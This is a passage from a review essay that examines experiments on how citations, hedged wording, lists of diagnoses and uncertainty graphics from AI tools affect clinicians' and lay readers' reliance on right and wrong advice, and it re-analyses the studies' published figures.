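Vinas and colleagues also concede that following the labels may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, had no patient histories, and in ordinary practice learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues still argue that the recovery rates should at least have changed the physicians' ratings of effectiveness. The second experiment supports this argument better than the first, whose evidence is harder to interpret than it looks.

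### Citations as a mark of certainty

Some language models cite sources for their answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a preprint from August 2026, Chanda, Wies and colleagues argue that a citation may work like a statement of confidence, even though it isn't one. They built CORA, a tool that searches guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages, answers a question from them and lists the passages it used. They tested it with 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency.

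The physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages and marked whether each passage supported that answer. They could then keep or change their own answer. Nobody told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. On the two measures from Schemmer and colleagues, they adopted right advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right. These averages conceal a sharp split according to how the physician judged the citations:

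| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Right in the end, both kinds of case | 101 of 144 (70%) | 40 of 75 (53%) |
| Would have been right by always adopting CORA's answer | 121 of 144 (84%) | 50 of 75 (67%) |

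When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians were much more willing to give up their own, whether or not CORA was right. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a cited passage can match the topic, with the right disease and drug, but lack the specific fact that would make the answer correct. A reader who recognises the topic may think she has checked the answer when she has checked only the topic. The researchers had removed the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so the reputation of a source can't account for the effect.

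It is also reasonable for physicians to be influenced by citations. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supportive citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not. A supportive citation was therefore evidence of accuracy, much as a well-calibrated percentage would be. But physicians couldn't use the citation to identify which supported answers were wrong, and they were least likely to catch those errors.

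The last two rows of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, show that physicians would have finished with more right answers if they had adopted CORA's answer in every one of these disagreements, even where they found no supportive citation. By the standard of Guo and colleagues, who compare people with an ideal decision-maker, the physicians relied on CORA too little overall, which complicates the description of this as false reliance. When they found no supportive citation, they rejected wrong advice 92% of the time, but they also turned down 33 of 50 right answers. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and the physicians couldn't have known CORA's accuracy in advance.

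The drop in resistance from 92% to 35% is based on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals, 79–100% and 17–53%, are wide but do not overlap, so the association between perceived support and reliance is unlikely to be pure chance. Its cause is less clear, because physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician already inclined to change her mind may have been readier to mark a passage as supportive. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the quality of the citations or test how physicians would treat the same answers without any.

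### The confidence heuristic

A more general explanation for why people follow advisers who sound sure is the confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments with college students. The students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident, giving more extreme probabilities than his record justified. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought he knew more, and in the third experiment they also credited him with more correct predictions.

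An opposing view, the calibration hypothesis, is that people reward confidence only when it is justified. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested both views. In its first study, 184 people, most of them students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant had one fictional adviser, who was either accurate or inaccurate and either confident (95% sure on average) or unconfident (30% sure). Participants learned the true weight after each of the first five guesses. Confidence helped the accurate adviser, but participants gave the confident but inaccurate adviser low credibility ratings.

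In a second study, participants either couldn't find out how accurate the adviser was or had to pay to find out. Confident advisers kept their influence regardless of accuracy. The more confident the adviser, the less interested participants were in buying information about his record. If clinicians behave the same way, a tool that sounds certain could both persuade them and discourage them from checking it.

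The physicians in Vinas's experiments went on believing a tool that was wrong, even though they received free and immediate feedback on every patient they treated. This seems to contradict the first of these studies, but the feedback was much harder to interpret than in the weight-guessing task. There, an adviser who was 95% sure of one weight was plainly wrong if the scales showed another. In Vinas's experiments, no single patient could refute the label "highly sensitive", because 30% of treated patients failed to recover in any case. To test the label, a physician had to keep track of four recovery rates, for treated and untreated patients in each group. She also had to give the drug to patients who, according to the AI, would benefit little from it, which most physicians would see as a drawback.

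In that respect, her position was closer to that of the participants in Sah's second study, who could check but only with effort or money. The physicians' behaviour is consistent with that study's result but doesn't confirm it, because Vinas and colleagues never varied how confident the AI seemed. A physician might have followed a tentative label just as readily.

The heuristic is also hard to apply to unmarked advice. Price and Stone compared extreme probabilities with moderate ones, and Sah and colleagues compared advisers who were 95% and 30% sure. In both cases the adviser stated a level of confidence. A tool that prints "Start anticoagulation" gives no such level, so the clinician has to infer one. She may assume that the tool prints an instruction only when it is almost certainly right. If she knows that it prints every recommendation in the same form, she may infer nothing.

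People don't always prefer the more confident adviser, either. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think reflectively can see moderately confident forecasters as more expert than highly confident ones, although this preference disappears when the situation itself seems highly certain. Forecasters can also appear more expert by varying their confidence between predictions. These experiments concerned financial advice, products and sport. If the same is true in medicine, a tool that sounds equally sure about every patient could seem less expert to some clinicians than one whose confidence varied.

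### Would a hedge have stopped them?

The experiments don't show that the lack of expressed doubt caused clinicians to follow wrong advice, because almost none of them included the same advice with a hedge. Bond, Novotny and colleagues compared wrong diagnoses with right ones and with no diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues compared wrong advice with right advice, and AI sources with human ones. Vinas and colleagues compared two labels, neither of which expressed doubt. The wording of uncertainty stayed the same within each study, so it can't explain the differences in the results.

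Clinicians could have followed the wrong advice for several other reasons. The wrong diagnoses in Gaube's study were plausible, came with supporting findings and followed an introduction that presented the adviser as an expert. A proposed diagnosis may also draw attention to findings that fit it, and adding a word such as "probably" would not necessarily prevent this. The physicians in Vinas's study had little other information to use. Some clinicians would have made the same mistake without the advice. A hedge might reduce reliance in some of these cases but not in others. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that the fluent, assured language of generative models increases automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

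In the last round of the Brno experiment, doctors saw a list of four possible diagnoses, which suggests that the diagnosis is uncertain. They were much more accurate with four than with none, and Novotny and colleagues recommend showing several. But the gain may not reflect the expressed doubt, because one of the four was always right and doctors only had to choose among them. A real machine can't guarantee that its list contains the answer. The round also came last for everyone, when the doctors had already seen each tracing twice.

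One ECG experiment, reported in *SPICED-ACS*, did include advice both with and without a sign of certainty. In 2019, Knoery, Bond and colleagues showed 91 doctors, nurses and ambulance staff 36 tracings and asked whether each one met the criteria for a STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. Most tracings carried a randomly generated percentage presented as the computer's certainty of a STEMI, and the rest had none.

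Knoery and colleagues conclude that a certainty percentage improved accuracy, but by their own counts clinicians were right less often with a percentage (1,868 of 2,535 readings, 74%) than without one (574 of 727, 79%). They also report odds ratios comparing low, medium and high percentages with no percentage, which imply accuracies of 81%, 75% and 65%. Applied to the number of readings at each level, these accuracies give the same total of 1,868 correct readings, so the mistake is probably in the headline result. Only the drop for high percentages was statistically significant.

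Even that drop may have little to do with certainty. The number of readings at each level is consistent with all 91 clinicians seeing the same eight tracings without a percentage and the same nine with a high one, and those nine may have been harder to read. Accuracy was also about the same whether the percentage pointed towards the right answer or away from it, which is hard to explain if clinicians were following the number.

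A convincing test would randomly assign clinicians to see the same recommendation about the same patient with or without a hedge. For example, some could see "Start anticoagulation" and others "Start anticoagulation; a clot is likely, but this is uncertain". Some of the recommendations would be right and some wrong, and at first the hedge would appear equally often with each, so that it gave no clue to which were wrong. Researchers would also need each clinician's own answer, or a group that received no advice, to identify the mistakes that the advice caused.

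The lack of a hedge can be blamed for overreliance only if clinicians follow wrong advice more often without a hedge than with one. Comparing how often they follow right advice in each form would show whether the hedge also leads them to reject good advice. A trial with pharmacists made this kind of comparison between advice with stated confidence and advice without it. Chanda and colleagues propose a similar design for citations, which would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support the answer, match only its topic or contradict it, or with no source at all.

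Such an experiment needs many more wrong recommendations than most of these studies contained. Suppose clinicians follow half of unmarked wrong recommendations, as Gaube's radiologists did, and 40% of hedged ones. Researchers would need about 390 decisions on each kind of wrong advice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if every decision were independent. Gaube and colleagues' 265 physicians made 530 decisions on wrong advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who had started with the right answer faced wrong advice only 48 times.

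## Does softer wording make clinicians more careful?

A tool can soften its advice by reporting a finding instead of giving an instruction, using a less assertive tone, listing several possible diagnoses, or opening with "I'm not sure, but". Experiments with clinicians have tested the first three, but the clearest tests of an explicit hedge used lay readers. The question in all of these experiments is whether people became more selective about which advice they followed or only more reluctant to follow any of it.

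### An instruction or a flag

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared prescriptive with descriptive advice. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians by emailing hospital staff and residents in the United States and Canada, and 516 lay people through social media and university mailing lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men in mental health emergencies, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers advised participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

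The researchers randomly assigned the man's race and religion, so the same situation might involve a white man for one participant and an African-American man for another. The advice came from either a biased or an unbiased language model. The biased model was much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American or Muslim men. The researchers produced this bias by training GPT-2, an early language model, on only 2,000 short sentences.

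Some participants received the instruction "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others received the flag "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". A separate group received no advice. Although "risk" implies some doubt about what the man will do, neither message gave the model's level of certainty, so the experiment tests descriptive advice rather than hedging itself.

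Without advice, neither clinicians nor lay people were significantly more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. Among clinicians who received biased instructions, however, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. With biased flags, the ratios were 1.12 and 0.79, and neither differed significantly from 1 (no disparity). Lay people showed the same pattern.

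Adam and colleagues also measured how strongly each kind of advice influenced the decision. The figures below compare the odds of calling the police when the advice favored calling them with the odds when it did not. A ratio of 1 means the advice had no influence.

| Advice | Clinicians (95% confidence interval) | Lay people (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, unbiased model | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) |
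| Instruction, biased model | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

Clinicians followed both models less when the advice came as a flag instead of an instruction, and the drop was larger for the biased model. If a clinician calls the police in 30% of cases when the model doesn't suggest it, an instruction from either model would raise that rate to about 55%. With a flag, the rate would be about 40% for the unbiased model and about 27% for the biased one.

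This looks like selective caution, and Adam and colleagues conclude that flags left clinicians enough leeway to correct for the model's shortcomings. The evidence that clinicians were selective is weaker than the evidence that flags reduced reliance. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the fall in reliance on the biased model was too large to be chance, but the difference between that fall and the smaller one for the unbiased model could easily be chance. Lay people largely ignored flags from both models, which is general reluctance rather than selective caution.

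It is also unclear how clinicians could have told the two models apart, since each clinician saw only eight calls, all with advice from the same model. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have noticed that the biased model pointed to the police more often than seemed reasonable. If that is right, the flag helped because the model's errors were all in the same direction. It might help less with a tool that misses a clot in one patient and reports a nonexistent one in the next.

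The instruction and flag groups differed in more than wording, which limits what can be concluded about its effect. The instruction groups saw a message on every call, because the model recommended medical help whenever it did not recommend the police, while the flag groups saw no message on calls the model judged safe. Some of the stronger influence of instructions may therefore come from the explicit advice to send medical help. The comparison would have been closer if the flag groups had been told "our model has found no risk of violence" on the remaining calls.

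The calls in the experiment also had no right answers. Bias is a difference between groups of patients, and a biased model can still be right about a particular man. The results therefore show that flags protected clinicians from adopting an unfair pattern, but not how often clinicians followed wrong advice or rejected right advice.

### Tone and the clinician's experience

A tool can also present the same conclusion more or less forcefully. *Personalized AI for Medical Diagnosis* (FMCalisto, 2023) describes an experiment in which 52 clinicians compared a conventional tool for diagnosing breast images with one that adapted the assertiveness of its advice to the clinician, on the theory that novice and experienced radiologists respond best to different tones.

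The adaptive tool did better on every outcome in the summary, which gives no figures. Clinicians, especially novices, diagnosed faster and more accurately with it. They also reported trusting it more and finding it more reliable. An article by Simbo AI says that interns and junior clinicians were 1.38 times faster in the work by Calisto's team. In *Personalized explanations for clinician-AI interaction in breast imaging diagnosis*, Calisto, Abrantes and colleagues (2025) again adapted the tool's communication to the clinician's expertise.

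Wording that makes clinicians accept advice more readily could both speed up their work and increase their trust, so neither result shows that they were more careful. Higher accuracy is more encouraging, but novices may have just followed the tool's correct advice more often. The adaptive tool also changed its explanations, not only its tone, so the improvement might have come from clearer reasons.

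The comparison therefore supports adapting a tool to its users more than using any particular tone. To find out whether a suggestive tone protects novices, researchers would have to give both novices and experts advice in each tone, with the same explanations, and count their responses to right and wrong advice separately.

### Several diagnoses instead of one

A list of possible diagnoses is an implicit hedge because it offers more than one answer. The lists in the Brno ECG experiment always included the right answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested lists that could be wrong.

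Researchers asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. The cases came from the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from options. A control group of 24 worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, a language model, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses in order of likelihood, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

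| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for the first on the list, 80% for the whole list | 80% |
| Gain over working alone, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
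| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two rows depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. For the list of diagnoses, these rows show how often radiologists adopted the first one.

The list gave no clear benefit over working alone, and radiologists who used it adopted wrong diagnoses at more than twice the rate of those who saw a single diagnosis. A hedge should make such errors less common. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing a list of options makes people less likely to think of others. They cite earlier research in which people were more likely to mistake a longer list for a complete one.

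That explanation fits some of the errors better than others. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong for seven patients. For four of them, the right diagnosis was not on the list, so a radiologist who considered only the five options could not have chosen it. For the other three, it was further down, and a radiologist could have found it by treating the list as an expression of doubt. Radiologists seem often to have treated the first entry as the recommendation and the other four as background.

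However, the three groups saw different mistakes. GPT-4 was wrong about five patients when it gave a single diagnosis, seven when it gave a list and four when it reasoned step by step. The extra errors in the lists may have been ones that radiologists would have made anyway. With so few wrong diagnoses, one or two such errors could shift the percentages considerably.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this problem by keeping only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three forms or wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists were right 95.8% of the time with the list, 94.0% with reasoning, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 77.6% working alone. The percentages are consistent with a subset of eight patients, and such high accuracy suggests that GPT-4 was right about most of them. Lists therefore seem to work well when the tool is right, but problems arise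 when the first entry is wrong, which is when a hedge is supposed to help.

Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain, which Spitzer and colleagues attribute to radiologists' improved ability to spot errors. Their figures support that explanation for the comparison with the list, but not for the comparison with a single diagnosis. Radiologists followed 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning and between 25% and 31% of those that came with almost no reasoning. Reasoning did better than a single diagnosis because GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned, and radiologists were more willing to accept its right answers.

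### "I'm not sure, but"

None of these experiments with clinicians tested the effect of only adding a phrase of doubt before an otherwise identical answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 members of the American public, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They excluded another 252 people who failed quality checks.

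The participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and all of them could search the internet. Most also saw an answer to each question, with links to its sources, from a fictional AI search engine. These answers actually came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose questions so that half the answers were right and half were wrong.

One group saw AI answers without hedges. For a second group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right. A fourth group worked without the AI.

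| | No hedge | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

The first-person hedge significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with no hedge. The impersonal hedge changed both in the same direction, but those changes could be due to chance. The agreement rate in the group without the AI shows how often people would have reached the AI's answers anyway.

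Kim and colleagues analyzed the AI's right and wrong answers separately to find out whether readers had become selective. The figures below are rates of following the AI, which can be calculated from their accuracy results because every question had only two answers.

| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
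| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

With a first-person hedge, readers followed wrong answers 19 percentage points less often than the group that saw no hedges, and followed right answers about as often. Designers would hope for this selective caution. With an impersonal hedge, readers followed wrong answers 15 points less often and right answers 5 points less often than the no-hedge group. The analysis was exploratory, so these estimates need to be tested again.

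A comparison within each group is less favourable. Readers in the impersonal group followed 94.8% of right answers without a hedge and 83.1% of those with one, possibly because hedging some answers made the others look more certain. The experiment assigned hedges at random, so any extra confidence in the unhedged answers was unjustified.

The hedges carried no information, so they probably helped people reject wrong answers by prompting them to check elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported using their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers, compared with 23.0% of unhedged ones. Those who found better information could correct the AI's mistakes and confirm its right answers. A clinician who has to decide about anticoagulation before a scan may have nothing comparable to consult, so a hedge might lower her reliance on right and wrong advice alike.

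The AI's low accuracy also favoured caution. Suppose a tool answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. If every answer carried the impersonal hedge and readers responded as they did to hedged answers here, they would accept about 15 fewer of the 100 wrong answers than readers who saw no hedges, but reject about 49 more of the 900 right ones. The hedge would do more harm than good unless accepting a wrong answer was much more serious than rejecting a right one. On Kim's estimates, a first-person hedge would still help, but only because they show no loss on right answers. A loss of three percentage points would cancel the gain.

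Hedges did not remove overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a first-person hedge gave the same wrong answer 48.0% of the time, compared with 35.3% for people without access to the AI.

All of this evidence comes from lay people answering questions that the researchers chose because few participants would know the answers. Clinicians usually have their own opinion, which could make a hedge more effective because they may feel freer to prefer their own judgement. A hedge could also be redundant if they already discount advice that contradicts them. Kim's experiment didn't ask participants for their own answers first, so it can't show how people with an opinion responded.

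### The same hedge in different settings

Kim and colleagues did not find a significant difference between the first-person and impersonal hedges in agreement or accuracy. They still emphasise that the choice of words matters, since only the first-person hedge had significant effects on these measures. On single answers, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect, cutting agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person hedge cut it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a change that could be due to chance.

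The two results are compatible if the first-person hedge affected people's view of the whole system. Readers in that group followed even unhedged wrong answers less often, and they were less willing to use the AI. One complained that it was "very non-committal". The impersonal hedge did not reduce willingness to use the AI, and it affected reliance only on the answers that contained it. A hospital that wants clinicians to keep using a tool but check particular recommendations might therefore prefer the impersonal form, although no one in Kim's experiment was a clinician.

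Participants also explained the two hedges differently. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the doubt to limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group was more likely to think that the sources conflicted or that the question was inherently hard (51.5% against 41.3%). Similarly, a clinician might read "I'm not sure whether this is a clot" as doubt about the answer and look for a better opinion, but read "It's unclear whether this is a clot" as doubt about the patient that nobody could resolve yet. A few participants thought that the AI hedged to avoid responsibility for mistakes, and such readers might take little warning from a hedge.

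Kim and colleagues cite marketing research by Oba and Berger, who found that a personal hedge such as "I feel like" was more persuasive than "It feels like". In the medical experiment, however, the first-person hedge persuaded people less. Kim and colleagues reconcile the findings by proposing that a personal voice makes readers pay more attention to the message, whatever it is. If so, it would strengthen both warnings and sales pitches, and a tool that wrote "I'm certain" could be especially persuasive.

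The effect of wording depends on the reader as well as the setting. In Adam's experiment, the same flag from the unbiased model influenced clinicians but had no significant effect on lay people. Adam and colleagues suggest this may be because clinicians are more familiar with decision support. If so, wording tested on lay people could have a stronger or weaker effect on doctors. Kim and colleagues tested only English phrases on people in the United States, so a manufacturer that translates "I'm not sure, but" for hospitals elsewhere can't assume that the translation will reduce reliance by the same amount.

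### Do readers check more when they see doubt?

Kim's participants looked for other evidence when an answer included a first-person hedge, as a careful reader might. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a later experiment in which some ways of showing doubt had the opposite effect. Its 192 participants were Americans with university degrees who had used language models before and did not work in medical occupations. They answered eight questions similar to Kim's, again with an AI that was right on half of them.

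Everyone saw the same text in the AI's answers, but three of the four groups also saw how uncertain the answers were. One group saw a single bar for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The third saw the answer with doubtful words shaded red. The experiment tests whether people become more careful when they can see which part of an answer is doubtful. It doesn't test verbal hedges, because the uncertainty was shown with graphics and numbers.

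| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Separate claims | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

No display reduced agreement with wrong answers. Shading single words significantly increased agreement overall, and the increase was similar for right and wrong answers, so these readers relied more on the AI without becoming more selective. The bar for the whole answer seems to have done worst, since readers who saw it agreed less when the AI was right and slightly more when it was wrong. This could be chance, and the paper's text and table differ by a few points on agreement with wrong answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

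The largest change was in how often people checked the AI's answers. People who saw scores for separate claims opened a source link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty. They also searched the web less often, on 24.7% of questions compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let readers judge the answer's reliability without outside sources. One participant explained that the AI had already summarised "all key information". But these readers were no more accurate than the others, and they were less confident in their own answers than people who saw no uncertainty.

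This might happen because a detailed display of doubt makes it look as if someone has already checked the recommendation. If a tool lists three arguments for a clot and one against, with a score for each, a clinician may feel less need to return to the notes, even though the tool generated both the arguments and the scores. Chanda and colleagues suspected that citations have a similar effect.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences, because each display also used a different graphic and a different method of estimating uncertainty. For single words, the researchers used the probability that the model assigned to each word as it generated the answer. A model can assign high probabilities to the words of a medically wrong answer, so an incorrect answer may contain little red. Villavicencio and colleagues also left the AI's scores unadjusted, including those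 that showed too much confidence in wrong answers. Their participants may have been responding sensibly to displays that showed little uncertainty.

Some participants used the red shading to decide what to check. For a clinician, marking the specific point of uncertainty could be more useful than hedging the whole recommendation. If she reads "Start anticoagulation; I'm not sure whether the patient has had a recent bleed", she can check the notes or ask the patient, whereas "I'm not sure, but start anticoagulation" gives her nothing specific to check.

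## Do numbers work better than words?

No trial seems to have given clinicians the same advice in all three forms: with no stated uncertainty, with a verbal hedge and with a number. In the closest match, pharmacists checked prescriptions with a tool that either did or didn't show a graph of its confidence, but no group saw a verbal hedge.

An older study by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) may have come closer. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) cites it as research on how numerical and textual statements of confidence affect clinicians' trust and reliance. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) cites it as showing that people who know too little about a subject rely on a tool too much, especially when it shows its uncertainty. Neither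 paper gives figures from the study.

Comparing results from separate experiments can't show whether numbers work better than words. Kim and colleagues attached "I'm not sure, but" to answers at random, so the hedge gave readers no clue about which answers were wrong. Most of the numbers and graphs described below came from a model's own calculations and did give such a clue. If a graph helps people more than Kim's hedge did, the reason may be the information in it, and a hedge attached to the answers more likely to be wrong might have worked just as well. A fair comparison would start from one estimate, such as an 82% chance of a clot, and show the number to some clinicians and "a clot is likely" to others.

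### A graph of confidence for pharmacists

Before a pharmacy hands over a prescription, a pharmacist checks that the bottle contains the prescribed pills. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 licensed American pharmacists did this check on a screen. They compared a photograph of each filled bottle with a reference image of the prescribed drug, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each pharmacist did 100 checks alone and 100 with an AI tool, with the order of the two sets randomized.

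Fifteen of the pharmacists received unmarked advice, in which the tool showed only whether the pills matched the prescription in imprint, colour, shape and score (the groove for splitting a tablet). The other 15 saw the same yes-or-no checks and a histogram of probabilities. To make the histogram, the researchers ran their image-recognition model 50 times on each photograph, randomly switching off some of its internal connections each time, and plotted the results. A green peak meant that the runs agreed and the model's confidence was high, while a flat, multicoloured spread meant low confidence. Unlike a single percentage, the histogram showed how much the model's estimate varied between runs.

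The model normally identifies 98.46% of pills correctly. Lester and colleagues added mistakes so that pharmacists would see enough of them, which lowered its accuracy to 79%. By the paper's counts, the model still gave the right advice in 82 of the 100 cases, because in three cases it named the wrong drug but correctly reported a mismatch.

| Tool's advice | Decisions per group | Correct without histogram | Correct with histogram | Correct with no tool |
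|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right drug | 900 | 99.2% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Rejects a wrong drug | 330 | 91.8% | 96.1% | 81.2% |
| Accepts a wrong drug | 30 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 81.2% |
| Rejects a right drug | 240 | 81.2% | 86.2% | 94.6% |
| All cases | 1,500 | 94.2% | 93.1% | 91.3% |

The decision counts follow from the design, which had 15 pharmacists in each group. The last column comes from a different set of photographs, so it is only a rough baseline.

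Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against bad advice to approve a wrong drug. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, and everyone saw the same two photographs. The difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is 25 correct decisions against 23, so one pharmacist making two more correct decisions could account for all of it.

The histogram may have helped pharmacists catch more of the wrong drugs that the tool correctly rejected. Those who saw it let through about 13 of these 330 drugs, compared with about 27 for those who didn't. Across all 360 wrong drugs, they missed about 18 instead of 34. They also refused more of the right drugs, about 86 of 1,140 instead of 52, and most of the extra refusals were of drugs the tool had correctly approved. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to dispense a wrong drug than to check a right one twice.

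The histogram group followed the advice in about 14% of cases where it was wrong, compared with 19% in the other group, and in about 95% of cases where it was right, compared with 97%. Because most of the advice was right, the histogram group lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice than it gained by rejecting wrong advice, and was slightly less accurate overall.

Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram introduced doubt, which made pharmacists more likely to reject a drug whatever the tool advised. This explanation fits three of the four situations. It doesn't fit the fourth, where the tool wrongly rejected the correct drug and the histogram group rejected it less often than the other group (13.8% against 18.8%). When the tool rejected a drug, the histogram may have helped pharmacists judge whether the rejection was sound. When the tool approved one, the histogram seems mainly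 to have made them hesitate.

With 15 people in each group, a few unusually cautious pharmacists could account for much of the pattern. The group that saw the histogram was also younger, with an average age of 36 compared with 43, and included one pharmacist who had worked for more than 20 years, while the other group had five. Everyone also worked unaided, so the researchers could have compared each group with its own baseline, but the published results combine both groups' unaided decisions.

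A companion analysis of the trial, summarised by Lester and colleagues, found that the histogram increased pharmacists' trust in the tool. But pharmacists who saw it accepted the tool's correct approvals less often. A manufacturer that judged the histogram by a trust questionnaire would conclude that it increased reliance, although it reduced reliance in the most common kind of case.

### Quicker decisions, longer looks

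Pharmacists who saw the histogram also decided faster in all four situations, by between 0.3 and 1.9 seconds on average. When the tool rejected a correct drug, for example, they took 7.6 seconds, compared with 9.3 for the other group. This is surprising because they had more to read.

Eye-tracking data from the same trial make this finding more surprising. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the participants' webcams to record where they looked. Pharmacists who had the histogram spent a median of 0.92 seconds looking at the photograph of the filled bottle, compared with 0.80 seconds for those who had the tool without the histogram. Their eyes also settled on the photograph more often, 5.1 times per check instead of 4.3.

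The two findings are compatible because reaction time covers the whole decision, while dwell time counts only the time spent looking at a particular part of the screen. The median dwell times for all the parts add up to about 1.9 seconds with the histogram and 1.6 without, but average decision times ranged from about 5 to 9 seconds. The dwell figures therefore leave out most of the decision time, so a pharmacist could look at the pills for a tenth of a second longer and still finish a second sooner.

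Differences in analysis may also have widened the gap. Lester and colleagues compared average reaction times, which a few very slow decisions can raise. Tsai and colleagues compared medians and excluded extreme dwell times, leaving 1,365 of 1,500 checks without the histogram and 1,391 of 1,500 with it. If some of the older pharmacists occasionally took a very long time, this would have raised their group's average without much affecting its median. The tests on dwell times also treated each check as a separate observation, although each group contained only 15 people, so the differences are less certain than the reported significance implies.

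The photograph was the last thing pharmacists looked at in only 24.4% of checks with the histogram, compared with 47.7% without it. They looked at the histogram last in 50.6% of the checks that included it. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the histogram confused pharmacists or made them second-guess the tool, so that they went back to the photograph to verify its advice, but if they usually did this, the photograph should have been last more often. Many may have inspected the pills first and used the histogram as a final check, although the screen layout could also have drawn their eyes to it last.

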